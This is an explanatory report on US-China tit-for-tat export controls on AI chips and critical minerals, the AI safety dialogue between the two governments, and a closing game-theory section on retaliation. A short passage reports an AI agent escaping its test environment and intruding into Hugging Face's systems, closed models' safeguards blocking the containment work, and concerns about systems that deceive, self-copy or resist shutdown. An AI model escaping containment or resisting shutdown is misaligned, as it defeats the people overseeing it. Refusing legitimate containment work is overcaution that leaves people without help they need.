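# Tit-for-tat technology restrictions and US-China cooperation on AI safety

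## Two governments that restrict each other's technology and talk about AI risk

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each restricts what the other can buy. They do this largely through export controls, which are legal rules that ban the export of certain goods, software or know-how, or require a licence for it. American chip controls cover advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, and remote use of the chips. Chinese mineral controls cover gallium, germanium, rare earths and other materials that makers of chips and weapons need. News reports call the exchange tit-for-tat, a loose term for any retaliation in kind. In autumn 2025 the two presidents agreed a truce in South Korea that suspends some of these measures and some tariffs. It currently runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness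 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Since May 2026 the two governments have also been setting up a dialogue on the risks of advanced AI and a line for reporting AI incidents.

On Monday 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department filed a rule against Chinese companies' use of restricted chips through data centres abroad. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on Thursday, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same day, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, in the wording of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third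 Summit* (2026).

A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the rule economic coercion and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Yet neither ministry threatened the AI talks in the statements that state media carried. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also kept the two subjects apart. After Shenzhen, he told CNBC that the presidents' agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). So a chip dispute and talks about AI safety can take place in the same week, but it is much harder to tell whether the dispute harmed the talks.

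### Why each side restricts the other

Washington's official reason for the chip controls of October 2022 is to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance, as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Morrison Foerster describe a wider purpose: to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier models (the most capable of their day), whether for military or civilian use. Bessent's remarks fit this wider purpose, since he argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. The difference matters for diplomacy because China could in principle answer a worry about weapons with some promise about them, but it is hard to see what promise about safety would satisfy a government whose aim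 is to stay ahead.

Controls also give a government something to bargain with, whatever its reason for imposing them. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, lists looser chip controls among Xi's top requests for the September summit in Washington. It is less clear how much bargaining power the controls provide. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent reported few Chinese orders for it, because China is building up its own chip industry.

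China's mineral export controls have the same mix of motives. The minerals are used in weapons as well as phones, so Beijing has a security reason to license their export. China also refines most of the world's supply of several of them, so a licence requirement quickly hurts American manufacturers, which makes it a convenient way to retaliate against chip controls. Chinese officials justify their countermeasures as a defence of sovereignty, security and development, and describe the American controls as an attempt to suppress China's high-tech industries under cover of national security.

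### Risks that the rivalry does not divide neatly

Three dangers come up again and again when people in either country argue for talking anyway.

Neither government gains when non-state actors, such as criminal gangs or terrorist groups, use capable models to attack power grids or develop pathogens. Bessent said the purpose of the talks after the May 2026 summit in Beijing was for the two countries to work out best practices for keeping powerful models from such groups. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, considers preventing such misuse the most promising place to begin. But most Chinese developers release their models openly, so anyone can download them and remove the built-in safeguards. An American proposal to keep dangerous models from criminals can therefore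 sound, in Beijing, like a proposal to stop Chinese companies from publishing theirs. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, warn Washington against using safety talks for that purpose.

Another is loss of control over AI agents, systems that act on their own to carry out long tasks. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent under test escaped its test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Xiao notes that an open Chinese model from the company Z.ai helped to contain it. According to Roytburg, Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that his team had tried closed American models first, but their safeguards had blocked the work. One incident is limited evidence, but in this case a Chinese product helped to fix an American failure.

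Scientists in both countries had worried about this earlier. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by officials and senior researchers on each side. They found Chinese technical standards that urge caution over models able to deceive people or copy or modify themselves, and testimony to the US Senate about systems that resist being shut off. Because they searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risk, their collection shows that the concern exists in both capitals but not how many people there share it.

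The last danger is an accident that looks like an attack. An AI system run by one country's military or by one of its companies could malfunction and disrupt a network in the other country, which would see an intrusion from a rival's territory and have perhaps hours to decide whether it was deliberate. Xiao argues that under strategic distrust a government may be unable to tell a technical failure from a deliberate act before it retaliates. Of the three dangers, this one depends most directly on the state of relations, because governments that trust each other are more likely to treat a malfunction as an accident. In a November speech, Bessent said that one purpose of the dialogue is to prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026).

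### Who restricts and who talks

BIS writes and enforces the American chip controls, but it did not act alone on the November rule. According to BIS (2026), the rule was the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, and the Council directed the bureau to issue it. The Treasury, which helped produce the rule that angered Beijing, also leads the AI talks with Beijing, as Chen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*.

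China has a similar overlap. Its Commerce Ministry administers the mineral controls and also announced the first round of AI talks under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, held in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Foreign Ministry speaks for China on both subjects. The only earlier round, held in 2024 under the Biden administration, was arranged differently. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a US team under the National Security Council and the State Department that treated the talks as specialised risk management, and a Chinese side that saw them more as one pillar of a stable relationship, somewhat like the old climate dialogues.

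According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the AI dialogue moved to the trade teams because they meet often and their channel is fairly stable. The analysis also predicts that the move will pull the dialogue towards trade questions, including export controls. Diplomats use "separation" (or "compartmentalisation") for keeping one set of talks going whatever happens in another, and "linkage" for making one depend on the other. MacCarthy and Schonander want separation, with chip controls off the agenda altogether. When the same officials handle both sets of talks, separation depends on their restraint, because no division between offices enforces it.

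The bodies that know how to test AI models are less involved in the talks. The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department created in 2025 out of the US AI Safety Institute. China had announced no plans for a formal institute when Wasil and Durgin wrote, but it has since formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that talks need this capacity to produce results, because without agencies that can evaluate models and authorise follow-through, leaders' endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process".

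People outside government fill part of the gap. Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1, talks between outside experts Track 2, and talks that include both Track 1.5. The best-known Track 2 example in this field is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Stuart Russell of Berkeley have called for red lines that would force the shutdown of any AI system that crossed them. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), a China-US Track 1.5 series that has run since 2023 held its third round in Beijing in August 2026. Chinese agencies and think tanks took part, and the American participants included people from the Asia Society.

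The tracks matter because companies and universities hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI, while governments hold the power to act on it, which Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap." Participants in Track 2 meetings can speak frankly because they cannot commit their governments, but this also means the meetings bind no one. The rivalry affects these meetings too. Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and asks for venues that scientists can attend without fearing that their next visa will be harder to get.

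### Three kinds of safety channel

A safety channel is any standing arrangement for exchanging information on AI risks. The two governments are using or discussing three kinds.

The dialogue is the most advanced part of the two governments' cooperation on AI. At the September 2026 summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two announcements. Both names refer to the same dialogue. They differ because Trump dislikes the term "AI" and his administration has stopped using it.

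In September, the two governments agreed to set up an incident line and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The line would let one government warn the other quickly when a model does something dangerous. As of mid-November, they had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

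An exchange of evaluation methods is so far mostly a proposal. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it has dangerous abilities. MacCarthy and Schonander would make sharing these tests a centrepiece of the talks, and they stress that neither side should have to concede anything in return. Each would describe its own practice and continue doing what it thinks wise.

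### What crowding out would mean

Xiao, writing ten weeks before the November rule, warned that reciprocal restrictions could become a cycle that undermines the dialogue, and advised both governments not to impose new ones just before a meeting. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter chip controls, disagrees. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that even an escalation of the controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". Both claims are forecasts from people who are also recommending a policy.

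The disputed effect is called crowding out. Restrictions crowd out safety cooperation when they prevent, suspend or strip the substance from cooperation that would otherwise have taken place. The size of the effect is the difference between the cooperation two governments would have had without a given restriction and the cooperation they have with it. A restriction could also increase cooperation, for instance if Beijing agreed to talks only in the hope of regaining access to some chips. The effect can't be measured directly because nobody can observe how much cooperation there would have been without the restriction.

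The timing of a restriction and a summit is therefore weak evidence of whether one affected the other. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the chip rule, so the rule did not cause the summit to be cancelled, but the presidents might still have agreed to more on AI in a calmer week. Thin results would not show that the rule was to blame either, since Trump distrusts AI rules and might have agreed to just as little without a chip dispute. He warned at Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On the morning of the September talks with Xi, he had already posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

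The long gap in official AI talks before 2026 is equally hard to interpret. More than two years passed between the Geneva meeting in May 2024 and the next one. During that time, Washington mostly tightened its chip controls, though not steadily, and the White House changed hands. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the Geneva failure on mismatched delegations, with American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. They add that the conversation then drifted into politics and trade, which at least hints that the wider dispute affected the meeting.

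A common cause can also increase both restrictions and talks. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in software, and held it back from the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point that revived interest in official talks. In June the US government used an export control order to restrict foreign access to Mythos and a sibling model. Much the same advance in capability thus pushed Washington towards both talks with China and limits on foreign access. Someone who only counted talks and restrictions each month would see both rise, and might conclude that restrictions are harmless to talks or even help them.

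Better evidence has to come from the diplomatic process itself. If a government suspends a channel and names a restriction as its reason, that is substantial evidence, although the stated reason can be a pretext. Agendas and delegation lists from before and after a new rule would show whether a meeting that still took place had lost its substance. Cooperation that nobody proposed because the moment was bad leaves hardly any trace, so the record probably understates how much cooperation restrictions crowd out. Other channels between the same governments offer a comparison. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said in Shenzhen that joint work against narcotics and online fraud had gone well and could go deeper. If the AI talks stopped after a chip rule while that work continued, the rule would be a much better explanation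 than a general worsening of relations.

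## How chip controls and mineral controls work

Chip controls and mineral controls both target a stage of a long supply chain that has few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using design software and machines from a few American, Dutch and Japanese firms. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). China also refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets.

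The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that networks of trade, finance and information grow around a few hubs. A government can use a hub against others if it has legal authority over it and agencies able to enforce that authority. It can shut a rival out, which they call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Their main examples were American power over bank messages and internet traffic, but the chip and mineral rules produce both effects too. BIS wrote in 2023 that the first chip controls targeted "key gateway items" that Chinese firms need and China does not make.

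### What the two sets of rules cover

BIS decides whether a chip needs a licence mainly by how fast it calculates. Since October 2023 it has measured this by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations per second the chip could perform at its theoretical peak, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by length puts chips that do many rough calculations on the same scale as chips that do fewer precise ones.

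For example, Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 528 units for the matrix arithmetic that AI needs, and each performs 1,024 operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, the chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second, according to Lockwood's *peak FLOPS*. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives 7,912 for the same chip because it halves the speed to remove a speedup from skipping zeros, but the figure of 989 never included that speedup.

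The first version of the rule, from October 2022, covered a chip only if its total processing performance (TPP) exceeded 4,800 and it exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links. The 2023 rule dropped the link speed and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, to stop manufacturers from avoiding the controls by selling several small chips in place of a big one. According to Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, a chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 now also needs a licence if its performance density is between 1.6 and 5.92.

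Nvidia then designed the H20. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*, it performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400. Nvidia kept the figure down by leaving only 78 processing blocks active, where the fastest H100 has 132. Tom's Hardware says the H20 is 3.3 to 6.7 times slower than the H100 in AI work, but Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* found it 20% faster at inference, the running of a trained model. Inference speed usually depends more on how quickly a chip reads its memory than on how quickly it calculates, and TPP does not count memory.

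Limits on finished chips would achieve little if China could make equally good ones, so Washington also controls chip-making machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened the existing controls on machines and imposed the first controls on HBM.

China's mineral controls use a list of materials rather than a formula. In August 2023 its Commerce Ministry began to require export licences for gallium, which is used in radar and power electronics, and germanium, which is used in fibre optics and infrared lenses. It added battery-grade graphite that December and antimony, an ingredient of ammunition and flame retardants, in September 2024. In April 2025 it added seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. In October 2025 it announced licence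 requirements for five more rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, as reported in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China also bans the export of much of its technology for separating rare earths and making magnets. Like the American limits on chip-making machines, this ban is meant to keep the other side from building its own supply.

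### Who needs a licence and who gets one

Whether a chip export needs a licence depends on the buyer's country and on where its parent company has its headquarters. The rules are strictest for Macau and a list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China, Russia and Iran. Selling chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore requires a licence, just as selling them to its parent in Shenzhen does. Exporters began to doubt this after May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the requirement to another part of the regulations. Holland & Knight (2026) report that BIS confirmed in guidance that the requirement still applies.

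A licence requirement can amount to a ban or a formality, depending on how BIS treats applications. For advanced chips to China, the norm was a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS refuses unless the applicant shows an unusual reason. The policy has wavered since 2025. That April, the Trump administration told Nvidia that even the H20 would need a licence, and in the summer it agreed to grant some. By December it had approved only limited quantities, and Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

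The H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, is almost six times as powerful as the H20. On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the chip from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, so BIS now considers memory as well as processing power. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that shipments to China will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The applicant must also list any remote users from China and other embargoed countries. This list is a small example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, because Washington can use it to see who in China uses the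 chips.

Under the January rule, a Chinese company now has some hope of getting H200s for use in China, but BIS still presumes denial if the same company wants them for a data centre in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes mixed signals about what Washington is trying to accomplish, since Congress was moving to restrict remote access in the same month. Bessent has reported few orders, so the looser rule has mattered less than its supporters or critics expected.

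BIS can also restrict specific buyers by putting them on its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to listed companies and institutions, and for many of them BIS refuses almost every application. Listed firms have often bought through subsidiaries with other names. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to any company at least half owned by listed firms. As part of the truce, it suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

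On the Chinese side, the exporter applies to the Commerce Ministry for a licence and names the final user and the use. The ministry has 45 working days to decide. The requirement applies to every destination, but in December 2024 Beijing also banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended that ban in November 2025. The suspension was due to lapse on 27 November 2026, but on 24 November the ministry extended it to 10 January 2027, which The Straits Times reports brought it into line with the rest of the truce. The ordinary licence requirement remains in force, as does a separate ban on sales to American military users. The pause on rare earth controls similarly covers the October 2025 additions and leaves the April licence requirements in force.

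### How the rules reach third countries

Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS treats a foreign-made item as subject to American law if its maker used certain American software, technology or equipment to produce it. TSMC cannot make advanced chips without such tools, so it needs a licence from Washington to sell them to a Chinese AI company, even if no part of the chips has ever been in the United States. The December 2024 rule applied the same principle to foreign chip-making machines, but exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands, which have comparable controls. Some senators want a bill that would compel those two allies to match American restrictions fully, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

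A second, older rule applies to foreign products that contain American parts. These products normally fall under US export law only if the American parts make up more than a quarter of their value, or more than a tenth for a few destinations. Lawyers call a share below that threshold *de minimis*, meaning too small to matter.

In October 2025 Beijing adopted a version of both rules for rare earths. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export goods in which listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value, and also for certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology. A $10,000 machine containing $10 of those rare earths would have needed a licence. The usual American threshold is 250 times higher. Manufacturers would have had to trace tiny quantities of metal through several layers of suppliers. The truce suspended the rule before it was due to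 take full effect on 1 December 2025, so nobody knows how strictly Beijing could have enforced it. BIS has had years to build up investigators, and foreign firms fear losing access to American suppliers and banks. China's ministry has less experience of policing sales between two foreign companies, although it could punish an offender by refusing its next licence.

### How buyers get round them

Smuggling is the oldest way around the chip controls. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace restricted Nvidia chips into China. The routes included purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It also maps the corporate ownership behind a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under US scrutiny. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese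 and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of over $3 billion is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because mismatched trade records can have innocent causes, such as goods in transit that only one country counts.

Renting chips was simpler, and BIS interpreted the law as allowing it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which they accessed over the internet. Chinese firms probably rent chips inside the United States too, but prefer third countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

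Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. It supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US officials suspect it of also passing chips on to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, as Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) recounts. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, diplomacy affected how strictly BIS enforced its rules as well as which rules it wrote.

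Minerals leak in the opposite direction, sometimes through the same countries. After China's December 2024 export ban, unusually large shipments of antimony began to reach the United States from Thailand and Mexico, neither of which mines much of it. Metal is easier to disguise than a server because it has no serial number and can be melted down and relabeled. The United States also needs only small quantities, such as some tens of tonnes of gallium a year.

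### The rule of November 2026

BIS concluded in January 2009 that a company providing cloud computing capacity is not exporting anything, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The interim final rule of 16 November 2026 keeps much of that view and controls the chip rather than the rental of computing power. Anyone who exports a controlled chip, or passes it on abroad, now needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

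According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold for "significant" is an aggregate TPP of 12 million for such customers, in one data centre or in several that share work over a network. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. For comparison, xAI's Colossus data centre had 150,000 H100s in June 2025, alongside newer chips. An operator could in principle stay below the threshold in each of several unconnected data centres, though training one large model across them would be difficult. The rule also applies to a data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after it has bought its chips, and the *de minimis* exemption does not apply. Online shops and social media companies may still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

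The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. They have fewer ways to show this when the designer or its parent is Chinese. BIS used the same document to repeal most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

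The rule is "interim final", which means that it takes effect before the public comments on it. It took effect on 19 November, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule's effect therefore depends largely on how many licences BIS grants in the winter. The rule also includes claims, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable, about whether earlier rental deals were lawful. Because the rule works through exports, it is hard to see how it would reach the data centres inside the United States where Carnegie suspects that Chinese firms also rent.

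### How much computing power China has

Analysts usually count computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same amount of arithmetic. Estimates for China differ mainly because analysts count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total |
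| ChinaTalk, from supply | Legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and Western cloud access | About 2.7 million |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | What China's AI work would need | About 2.8 million |
| Global Times, citing China's National Data Administration | Official "intelligent computing" capacity at the end of 2025 | 1.59 million petaflops, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the agency counts 16-bit operations |
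| Institute for Progress, in The Straits Times | Forecast shares of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 | Nearly a third rented overseas, 7% smuggled |

The smuggling figures come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which based its estimate on indictments and press investigations. Those documents account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The rest of the median is an allowance for undetected smuggling, so the true number could be far from it. The median implies a total of about 2 million, reasonably close to the 2.7 million in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which includes rented Western chips. The close match between ChinaTalk's two totals is weaker support than it looks, because the writer who estimated from demand admits to a good deal of guessing. The official figure, from Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing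 power* (2026), presumably leaves out computers abroad.

If the Institute for Progress forecast is right, a strictly enforced November rule and a successful campaign against smuggling would together threaten almost two-fifths of the computing power China expected to have by the end of 2027. The actual loss would be smaller, because BIS may license some existing data centres and Chinese firms would replace some of the remaining lost computing power with domestic chips.

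Estimates differ on how far Chinese chips could replace American ones. The Institute for Progress put China's output of AI chips at 1 to 4% of American output in 2025 and 1 to 2% in 2026, held back by shortages of both processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a higher estimate for processors. It estimates that SMIC, China's leading foundry, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that a third of these would be enough for millions of Huawei's AI processors a month. If SemiAnalysis is right, memory is the tighter limit, and the HBM controls matter more than the thresholds for finished chips.

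China still appears to be well behind in AI computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Chinese developers have also long relied on Western hardware, using it to train over 90% of 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

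It is harder to say how much of the gap the controls caused. China would have lagged even without them, since American cloud companies have spent far more on data centres. But Chinese firms went to great trouble to smuggle and rent chips they could not buy, which is good evidence that the controls kept them from owning as many as they wanted.

### What the mineral controls have done

Chinese exports of gallium and germanium stopped in August 2023, the first month of licensing, while exporters waited for paperwork. Chinese customs then recorded no shipments of either metal to the United States in the first ten months of 2024, so the ban that December mostly formalized an existing halt. Prices outside China rose steeply, with antimony roughly tripling in 2024. Even so, the US Geological Survey estimated that year that a complete ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy about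 $3.4 billion, a tiny fraction of its output.

The rare earth licensing rules of April 2025 did much more harm, because carmakers and arms manufacturers need rare earth magnets in almost everything they build. China's magnet exports fell to about 1,240 tonnes in May 2025, down 74% from a year earlier. The European price of dysprosium, which lets magnets work at high temperatures, roughly tripled within weeks. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week for lack of magnets. Exports more than doubled in June, once the ministry began to issue licences faster. According to the Straits Times, the mineral controls helped to pressure Washington into backing down in the 2025 trade war.

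Buyers can switch to other sources, but only slowly. Gallium and germanium are not scarce in the ground. Refiners recover gallium from aluminium ore and germanium from zinc smelting and coal ash, so a Western plant could produce either if someone paid for the equipment and accepted a higher price. Rare earths are harder to replace because the difficult, polluting step is separating them from each other, and China has most of the plants and skilled workers for it. Japan began looking for other suppliers after China interrupted its supplies in 2010. More than a decade later, it had cut China's share of its rare earth imports from around 90% to around 60%.

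### The two compared as weapons

Mineral controls do damage faster than chip controls. A factory holds a few weeks or months of magnets, and production stops when they run out, whereas a chip keeps working for years after the seller cuts off supply. The Institute for Progress found that developers have kept using a generation of chips to train frontier models for about four years. Chip controls therefore do damage gradually, as American developers move to newer chips and Chinese developers are left with older ones. If Bessent and Xi each applied their strongest measure on the same day, Bessent would have much less time to bargain.

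Either government can lift a restriction with a signature, but China can supply minerals for a year without giving up its leverage, because magnets go into cars and missiles and the buyer must come back for more. The United States cannot do the same with chips, because a chip that Washington allows Nvidia to sell stays in China permanently. China's suspensions also expire on fixed dates, so it could have retaliated for the November rule by letting one lapse, without announcing anything new. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that China keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further.

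Both chip and mineral controls push the target to become self-sufficient, and this effect is the most disputed part of the debate over chip controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his allies argue that tighter controls only hasten China's independence, and that sales would keep China reliant on American technology. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a plan that fits this argument, in which China would spend $295 billion on a national network of data centres running mostly on domestic chips. But Beijing was also pursuing self-sufficiency when it banned imports of the H20, a chip Washington was willing to sell. The Institute for Progress concludes that sales would add to China's computing power without slowing its chip industry, because Chinese factories cannot meet domestic demand anyway and the state guarantees them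 customers. BIS conceded in 2023 that its controls might open a market for Chinese suppliers, but imposed them anyway.

Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, under lenient and strict controls. If China fails to scale up its chip production, the American lead in 2030 is 5 to 1 under lenient controls and 17 to 1 under strict ones. If China succeeds, the lead is 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 respectively. Strict controls therefore add far more to the lead if China fails. The scenarios treat China's success as independent of the policy, whereas Huang argues that strict controls make success more likely. If he is right, the fair comparison might be between lenient controls with China failing and strict controls with China succeeding. The lead is 5 to 1 in both cases, so strict controls would have gained nothing by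 2030 except a larger lead in the years before.

The mineral controls have prompted a similar effort in the United States. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the country's only large rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years so that China could not bankrupt it by flooding the market. The company's large new magnet factory should begin to open in 2028. Refineries are cheaper and simpler to build than an advanced chip industry, so China's mineral controls may lose their effect sooner than American chip controls if American governments keep paying for alternatives after the shortage has passed.

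## What game theory says about retaliation in kind

Chip and mineral controls give each government a way to hurt the other, and each hopes the threat will deter the other. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a standard game theory model of when such threats work. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a trade dispute, cooperating could mean leaving trade as it is, and defecting could mean imposing a new restriction. The usual points, with A's first, are:

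| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator (5 points); R, the reward for mutual cooperation (3); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); and S, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector (0). A scores more by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Other numbers also make a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition means that players score more by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other.

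### When tit-for-tat sustains cooperation

If the players meet again, B can punish A later for what A does now. How much this worries A depends on w, the weight between 0 and 1 that A gives the next round relative to the present one. This weight reflects both the chance that there will be a next round and how much A cares about it. Three points in every round are then worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

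Suppose B plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying A's last move. Because B looks back only one round, A has three strategies worth comparing.

- Cooperating throughout earns R/(1 − w).
- Defecting throughout earns T once and P ever after, or T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good if w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 here.
- Alternating between defection and cooperation earns T and S by turns, or (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Cooperating is at least as good if w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 here.

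Tit-for-tat therefore deters A only if w is at least 2/3, the larger of the two fractions. At a weight of 0.6, A gets 7.5 points from cooperating, 6.5 from always defecting and 7.8 from alternating, so it does best to strike, accept the punishment and strike again. If w is only the chance of another round, a weight of 2/3 means the players expect three rounds, including the current one.

Repeating the game makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If one player always defects, the other does worse by cooperating, however long the game lasts.

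### Axelrod's tournaments

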